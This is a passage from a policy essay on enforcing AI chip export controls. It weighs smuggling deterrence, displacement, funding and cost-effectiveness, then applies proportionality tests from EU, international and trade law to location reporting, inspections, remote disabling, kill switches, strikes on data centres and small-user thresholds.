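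States are even harder to deter. A government that wants chips for military or strategic reasons may value them far above the market price, and China has less to lose from a supply ban because it is already barred from buying the best chips. A state can also make smuggling more attractive to others. If a state-backed buyer doubled the smuggler's profit to $4 million, the chance of punishment needed to deter a company that risked only the chips would rise from 17 to 29 per cent. Spending on enforcement can still reduce what such a state obtains, even if the state wants the chips just as much. Feldgoise similarly considers it impossible to prevent all smuggling, and says BIS's goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings.

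### Displacement

Smugglers can also respond to stricter checks by changing routes. Suppose they send 1,000 servers a year through each of two countries, and customs officers in both find 10 per cent, or 200 in total. One country then hires more officers and raises its rate to 40 per cent. If the smugglers did not react, the total would rise to 500. If they sent everything through the other country, the total would stay at 200, and the extra officers would have changed only the route. Raising the rate to 25 per cent in both countries would catch 500 whichever route the smugglers chose.

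The routes are varied enough to make this a serious concern. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They averaged about $270,000 each, small enough that a smuggler could redirect one without building anything new. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Malaysia but not for India.

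The United States has tried to prevent displacement by widening its controls. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* attributes this partly to the evidence of smuggling. BIS restricted exports to China and a few other countries in 2022, and in January 2025 its AI Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, extended some kind of restriction to all but 18 countries. Such broad rules leave fewer places to divert chips through, but they burden many honest buyers and, Rebuilding.tech warns, may push them towards suppliers outside the United States.

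Customers who cannot import chips can also use them remotely through the cloud, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls "a path of least resistance." This is still partly a success for enforcement, because a supplier can cut off access to a rented chip more easily than anyone can recover a smuggled one. But it changes the costs, because customs officers check a shipment once, whereas a cloud provider has to keep track of its customers for as long as they rent. The institute describes the new regime as more operational and more dependent on compliance work.

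If each country pays only for its own checks, the poorest or least interested countries will have the weakest ones, and smugglers will move there. An extra dollar may then do more good in the next likely transit country than in Malaysia or Singapore. That country has little reason to spend it, since most of the benefit goes to the United States and its allies. Those governments should therefore pay for much of the training, equipment and staff. The IAEA offers a model, because its members contribute to safeguards roughly according to their national income rather than the number of inspections they receive.

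A $50 fee on each exported chip would be another source of money. A million exports would raise $50 million, and the fee would add well under 1 per cent to the price of each chip. The US government already takes a share of some sales to China. Reason (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips, and Tom's Hardware reports a 25 per cent tariff on the more powerful H200. At 25 per cent, $1 billion of sales would raise more than BIS's annual budget. Funding BIS this way would be unwise, though, because the agency would have a financial reason to approve the exports it is supposed to control. A small fee on exports to all destinations would create a much smaller conflict of interest.

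### Whether the spending is good value

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a grey market growing faster than the regulatory system have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It predicts that someone will get around any single control. It still calls export controls a key tool but recommends combining them with other measures, so its argument is mainly against spending everything on one method.

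Reason goes further, claiming that the restrictions have pushed China towards self-sufficiency while doing little to curb its AI sector. It cites DeepSeek's January 2025 model, which achieved results comparable to OpenAI's with less advanced chips. That example is weakened by later evidence from DePue, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in models that DeepSeek released in 2026. If he is right, DeepSeek made an effort to use more advanced chips despite its reputation for managing without them.

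The self-sufficiency argument also holds only if China would have tried less hard to build its own chips had the United States kept selling to it. The Institute for Security and Technology found that a policy apparently meant to keep Chinese customers using American-designed chips did not seem to be changing China's push for its own. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government discourages purchases of American chips, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Enforcement may therefore speed up Chinese production somewhat, but looser controls would probably not have stopped it.

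Nvidia makes a different objection, that there is too little smuggling to worry about. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on internet addresses that appeared to be in China, though it warned that the chips might be elsewhere, because a company can route its traffic through China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, an Nvidia spokesman responded that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one per cent and called smuggling "a nonfactor". But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have caught. Epoch AI puts the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China has obtained legally or made itself. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in looser controls.

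The main reply to all these critics is that enforcement can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop China from getting chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that extending the American lead in AI would buy more time to manage its risks and give the United States more influence in international negotiations. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. If better enforcement had halved the smuggling, the total would have been a sixth smaller, which is a delay of about three months if China's stock doubles every year.

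A three-month delay could be valuable if governments used it to agree on safety measures, but would otherwise be nearly worthless. The delay would be shorter if Chinese companies replaced the missing chips with rented or domestic ones, though these substitutes usually have some disadvantage, or buyers would have chosen them first. Enforcement can also raise the price of smuggled chips. If smugglers have to charge 50 per cent more to cover their risks, a buyer with a fixed budget gets a third fewer chips, but the higher prices may also attract new smugglers.

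Suppose governments spent another $50 million a year on enforcement. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 implies that smugglers moved about 330,000 H100-equivalents a year. If the extra money reduced this by a tenth, each H100-equivalent kept out of China would cost about $1,500, less than a tenth of the price in the Supermicro case. If buyers replaced half of the missing capacity, the cost would double to $3,000. If smuggling fell by only 1 per cent and buyers replaced none of the missing capacity, the cost would be about $15,000, nearly the price of the hardware, excluding losses to companies, host states and lawful users. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is "unknowable" exactly how much smuggling the added costs of location checks would deter, so governments would have to guess how much smuggling a larger budget would prevent.

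## What proportionality permits

A proportionate measure is suited to its aim, no harsher than needed, and not excessive for what it achieves. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, whereas proportionality also limits how harshly an authority may treat the people it acts against. A measure can therefore be unlawful even if its total benefits exceed its harms.

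Suppose an authority wants to stop chips from leaving a data centre. Seizing them would cost the authority 1 unit and the owner 5. Sealing the servers and posting guards would cost the authority 6 and the owner 1. If either measure prevents 10 units of harm, seizure has the larger net benefit, 4 units compared with 3. Sealing and guarding the servers is still the proportionate choice, because it achieves the same result with much less harm to the owner. A court might accept seizure if the authority could not afford guards, but the authority would have to show this.

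Proportionality also limits how much of a shared cost one party has to bear. If a mistaken shutdown bankrupts an innocent cloud company, everyone else gets a little extra safety at that company's expense. Compensation only moves money from the public to the company, so it would not change the total costs and benefits, but it could make the shutdown much fairer.

### Tests in EU, international and trade law

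The EU's Court of Justice set out its three-part proportionality test in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. A measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim. It must also be the least onerous of the suitable measures available, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aim. The court upheld the ban because it intervenes in complex policy only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. It is stricter when a measure limits fundamental rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a law that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations, partly because the law covered people with no link to serious crime.

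The closest equivalent between states is the law of countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state takes to make another state stop a breach and repair the damage. The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as customary law.

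| Article | Rule | Example under a compute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Respond only to a breach by the target state, to make it comply, and reversibly where possible | Suspend chip deliveries to a state that hid a data centre |
| 50 | Do not use force or violate fundamental human rights | No missile strike on the data centre |
| 51 | Keep the response commensurate with the injury | Do not stop all deliveries over one late declaration |
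| 52 | Demand compliance and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to preserve rights | Ask the state to declare the site |
| 53 | Stop once the other state complies | Resume deliveries |
| 54 | Leaves open what states that were not injured may do | Other members may have no clear right to join in |

Many chip controls do not need to be justified as countermeasures. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, the official commentary on these articles, lists embargoes among the unfriendly acts that a state may take unless a treaty forbids them. States can take countermeasures only against other states. If a Malaysian data centre breaks the US remote access rule, Malaysia itself has not broken an international obligation, so the United States could not use the breach to justify suspending a treaty with Malaysia.

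Courts judge only roughly whether a countermeasure is commensurate with the injury, and they consider more than financial losses. The International Law Commission's *Article 51. Proportionality* describes a dispute in which France refused to let Pan Am switch to a different size of plane in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This measure was economically harsher, but the arbitrators accepted it because the dispute also raised an important principle about air travel. A state could similarly argue that hiding even a small data centre threatens a whole compute agreement.

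Self-defence is the main legal basis for using force without the UN Security Council's approval. The UN Charter permits it in response to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may act. The force must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative would work, and proportionate to the attack.

Trade law demands much less of a government that invokes national security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most export bans, but its Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether this exception applies. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency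 existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it. Even under that ruling, a government does not have to prove that it chose the mildest measure. An export ban could therefore survive a trade challenge and still fail the EU's necessity test.

### The risk of a mistaken countermeasure

A state that takes a countermeasure in the sincere but mistaken belief that another state has broken an agreement still acts unlawfully, because only an actual breach excuses the countermeasure. According to the International Law Commission, a state that relies on its own assessment "does so at its own risk". A state that acted whenever it was 95 per cent sure would act unlawfully about one time in 20.

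This rule is fair because the accuser decides how carefully to check, while an innocent target can do little to prevent the mistake. If sincere belief excused a mistake, a government could benefit from not looking too closely. The liability may be small, however. Losing $2.9 million of rent in a six-day freeze of 10,000 H100s would not discourage a government that feared a catastrophe, though it might persuade one to check again.

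A state may be right about a breach and still be unable to prove it in court. Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against alleged American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. When the company Corn Products International challenged the tax, the tribunal rejected Mexico's defence because it could not decide whether the United States, which was not a party to the case, had broken the agreement. The tribunal also found that the company had its own rights under the agreement, which a countermeasure against its government could not remove. A cloud company with similar treaty rights could sue over a shutdown, even if its home government had broken a compute agreement.

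The same caution applies to force. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice did not accept that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms were lawful self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the attacks that provoked them.

An innocent state may still get no compensation, since the court can usually hear a case only if both sides consent. It might then retaliate with countermeasures of its own. A compute agreement could reduce this danger by making arbitration compulsory and authorising inspections in advance. A state that requested an inspection on credible but mistaken information would then be using a right under the agreement, so the mistake alone would not make its request unlawful.

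### Four measures

| Measure | Evidence needed | Milder alternative | Others it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous location reporting for all exported chips | A serious general problem of diversion | Periodic checks, with reports only of failures | Lawful owners abroad |
| Inspection of one suspected site | Specific information about that site | Records, questions to the operator | Tenants with confidential work |
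| Remote disabling of a cluster | Strong evidence of a forbidden run in progress | Stop one customer's jobs, restrict the network | Other tenants and the people they serve |
| Destruction of a data centre | Near-certainty of an armed attack that nothing milder would stop | Cut off its power, disable it remotely | Staff, neighbours, and other countries if the conflict spreads |

A duty on all exporters to report chip locations does not require evidence against each owner, just as airport security does not require evidence against each passenger. The smuggling estimates are strong enough to justify some general check. Continuous reporting is harder to justify, because a daily check would reveal a missing server only a few hours later than continuous reporting would, and customs officers could rarely act within those hours. Continuous reporting would also show when each site's chips went offline,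 which could be commercially sensitive.

The Chip Security Act does not require continuous reporting. Under the version proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the Commerce Department could set different checks for different regions and companies, according to the risk of diversion. If a check failed to confirm a chip's location, the owner could have a reasonable time to repair the fault before anyone had to report it. These provisions would make the burden more proportionate if the department used them.

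**Inspection.** In the 1,000-site example, the informant's report would probably be enough to make an inspection proportionate. Under the necessity test, the authority must try questions and records first only if they would work as well as an inspection. They would not if they gave the operator time to erase logs. The inspectors should still look only at what they need. For example, they can count chips without reading a tenant's files.

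**Remote disabling.** A data centre's operator can already stop a customer's jobs, and a court with authority over the operator could order it to do so. Disabling chips without the operator's help would require new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to put thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that ran down as the chip computed, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out unless it received a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area.

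Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to become widespread. It would therefore not affect most existing chips. Choosing the length of the allowance would also be difficult. A 29-day allowance would give lawful users time to find another provider after the authority refused a new licence, but 10,000 H100s could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. With a one-day allowance, a broken licence server could stop every chip by the next day.

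The evidence for an automatic shutdown is also weak. According to Ansari, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. No published study gives the false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a cluster was training a model, not that the training was illegal. A person should therefore review the evidence before anyone disables a cluster.

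**Destruction.** An airstrike cannot be a countermeasure because Article 50 excludes force. The attacking state would need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, and training a model is not in itself an armed attack. In 1981 the Council condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, although Israel argued that it was defending itself against a future bomb. Far fewer governments objected to Israel's 2007 attack on al-Kibar in Syria, but the limited protest did not establish a general right to destroy suspicious facilities.

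International law poses a serious problem for Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which contemplates military strikes. Members might argue that a state consents to such strikes by joining, but non-members have not consented. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council resolution authorising an attack on their data centres. Even in a lawful war, a commander may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.

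### A cluster shared with a hospital

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s has several tenants. One is using 7,000 chips for a suspected illegal training run, and a hospital network is using 500 to analyse scans. Disabling the whole cluster would stop both.

Let T be the harm to the hospital and its patients. The authority would cause T whether or not the suspect was guilty, so disabling the cluster is better than doing nothing only when

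p > (F + T) / (F + H)

With F and T at 1 unit each and H at 3, the threshold is 50 per cent, twice what it would be without the hospital. If the authority first moved the hospital's service to another provider, T might fall to 0.1 and the delay might reduce H to 2.9. The threshold would then be 28 per cent.

Moving the service would probably not take long. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 7,000 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the suspected run had already lasted two months, one more day would add less than 2 per cent to its compute. The argument for waiting is weaker if the run is within a day of finishing, or if the suspect is about to copy the model out of the data centre. In either case, inspectors could disconnect the suspect's 875 or so servers and leave the hospital's running. Disabling everything would fail the necessity test, because this alternative is milder and nearly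 as effective. If inspectors could neither enter the building nor trust its operator, the authority might have no such alternative.

The law of countermeasures gives the hospital only limited protection. A countermeasure may incidentally cost outsiders business or even bankrupt them, as long as it does not violate their rights, so a clinic that had to delay routine scans might have no claim. Unlike the formula, Article 50 forbids countermeasures that violate fundamental human rights, however high p or H is. A shutdown that would predictably kill patients could fall under this ban.

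After Hungary unlawfully abandoned its part of a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. In 1997, the International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. Similarly, a state that took over a shared cluster could be acting disproportionately even if another state had broken the agreement first. The comparison is imperfect because countries along a river have rights to its water under international law, whereas a cluster's tenants usually have only contracts.

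An operator might also host a hospital's systems on its cluster to make the cluster harder to shut down. An agreement could discourage this by requiring large data centres to keep essential services on separate servers, with a tested backup elsewhere. Inspectors would have to check these arrangements before an emergency, while there was still time to fix a faulty backup.

### The kill-switch clause

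The CAIS Action Fund claims that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause in Huizenga's version is weaker. Under that clause, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). So the Act would not oblige the department to require a kill switch, but it does not clearly prohibit the department from requiring one, and a neighbouring clause preserves its other enforcement powers.

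Critics have reason to watch what later rules might require. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, describes versions of the bill under which officials would have assessed further mechanisms, including ones that checked a chip's workload, slowed it down or switched it off. Huizenga's version instead calls for annual studies of methods to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and lets the department require enhancements later. The department must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. A clear ban on mandatory kill switches would settle the question better than the clause in his version does.

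### Privacy, trade secrets and sovereignty

Hoefer warns that a worldwide system for locating chips could reveal sensitive sites. This is a reasonable concern about a central database, since anyone who stole it could learn where a country kept much of its computing power. The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's version goes further and allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and to require companies to supply the information.

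Supporters also point out that chip companies already promote tools for monitoring power and temperature, which could reveal a customer's training schedule. Approximate location reveals less. But customers choose commercial monitoring for their own benefit and can often switch it off, whereas a legal duty would require sending information to a company that answers to a foreign government.

The CAIS Action Fund rejects comparisons between location checks on chips and the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device that let law enforcement read private messages. The two do differ, because a location check does not need access to a chip's data. The difference would become less clear if later rules also tried to detect unauthorised use.

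Foreign governments have a further objection because Huizenga's version exempts chips in the United States, so a Malaysian owner would face duties that an American owner would not. The stated aim of stopping diversion abroad explains the difference, but Malaysia still has an interest in deciding how officials monitor data centres on its territory. The bill does require the Commerce Department to clarify how its rules would work in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders. A better arrangement would let the host government see the same alerts and take part in any follow-up.

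International verification of the computations that clusters run would be much more intrusive. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, identify a tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. A state may have to reveal military or commercial secrets to prove compliance. They propose installing single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and sending its records to a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Computers there would test the records against the agreement's rules and release only the result.

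This could eventually answer much of the privacy objection. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but expect it to become possible after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited. Until the equipment exists, an authority that demands full access to a cluster cannot claim that a confidential check would serve the same purpose, and the operator cannot demand one. The two would have to negotiate which files inspectors may see.

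Sharing control could make a shutdown power less dangerous. Suppose three parties each hold a key: the host government, the supplier's government and an international body. If each had a 5 per cent chance of misusing its key, independently of the others, requiring two keys instead of one party's key alone would reduce the chance of a wrongful shutdown from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If each also had an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified request, the chance of a blocked shutdown would fall from 20 to about 10 per cent. Requiring all three keys would make misuse rarer still, but would raise the chance of a blocked shutdown to 49 per cent.

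These figures are optimistic if two keyholders are close allies, because they may make the same mistake or yield to the same pressure. Shared control also does not protect against a chip flaw that lets an attacker bypass the keys. A country whose hospitals depend on these chips could reasonably refuse any remote shutdown mechanism and offer inspectors access to the power supply instead.

### Low thresholds and small users

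Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification would have to cover small sites too. They call this assumption deliberately pessimistic. A high threshold would leave an obvious gap if the assumption is right, while a low one would burden universities, hospitals and start-ups for little benefit if it is wrong.

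The number of sites covered rises quickly as the threshold falls. By estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a limit of 0.1 megawatts would cover at least seven times as many data centres as one of 10 megawatts. The threshold of sixteen H100s in Scher and colleagues' draft would cover even more sites, because that many chips use a fraction of 0.1 megawatts.

Fixed costs also fall most heavily on small owners. If compliance cost every site $20,000 a year, that would be about 7 per cent of the annual rental value of 16 H100s at $2 an hour each, but only about 0.01 per cent for 10,000 H100s. An authority could reduce this difference by paying for the monitoring of small sites or by requiring less of them.

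A low threshold is easier to justify for registration than for monitoring. If registration took ten hours a year per site, the owners of 20,000 sites would spend 200,000 hours on it, roughly the work of 100 full-time employees. That is a modest burden for a list that could help inspectors connect the parts of a distributed training run. Continuous monitoring of the same sites would expose far more confidential work, nearly all of it lawful. A proportionate agreement could require owners of small clusters to register their chips and report sales, and reserve workload monitoring for large clusters and for small ones that investigators had a specific reason to suspect.

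Huizenga's version covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary processors, which spares people who own powerful gaming computers. A threshold based on computing power alone would catch more of these people as consumer chips improved. But the exemption would need regular review, because smugglers could start buying consumer chips in bulk if those became good enough for training.
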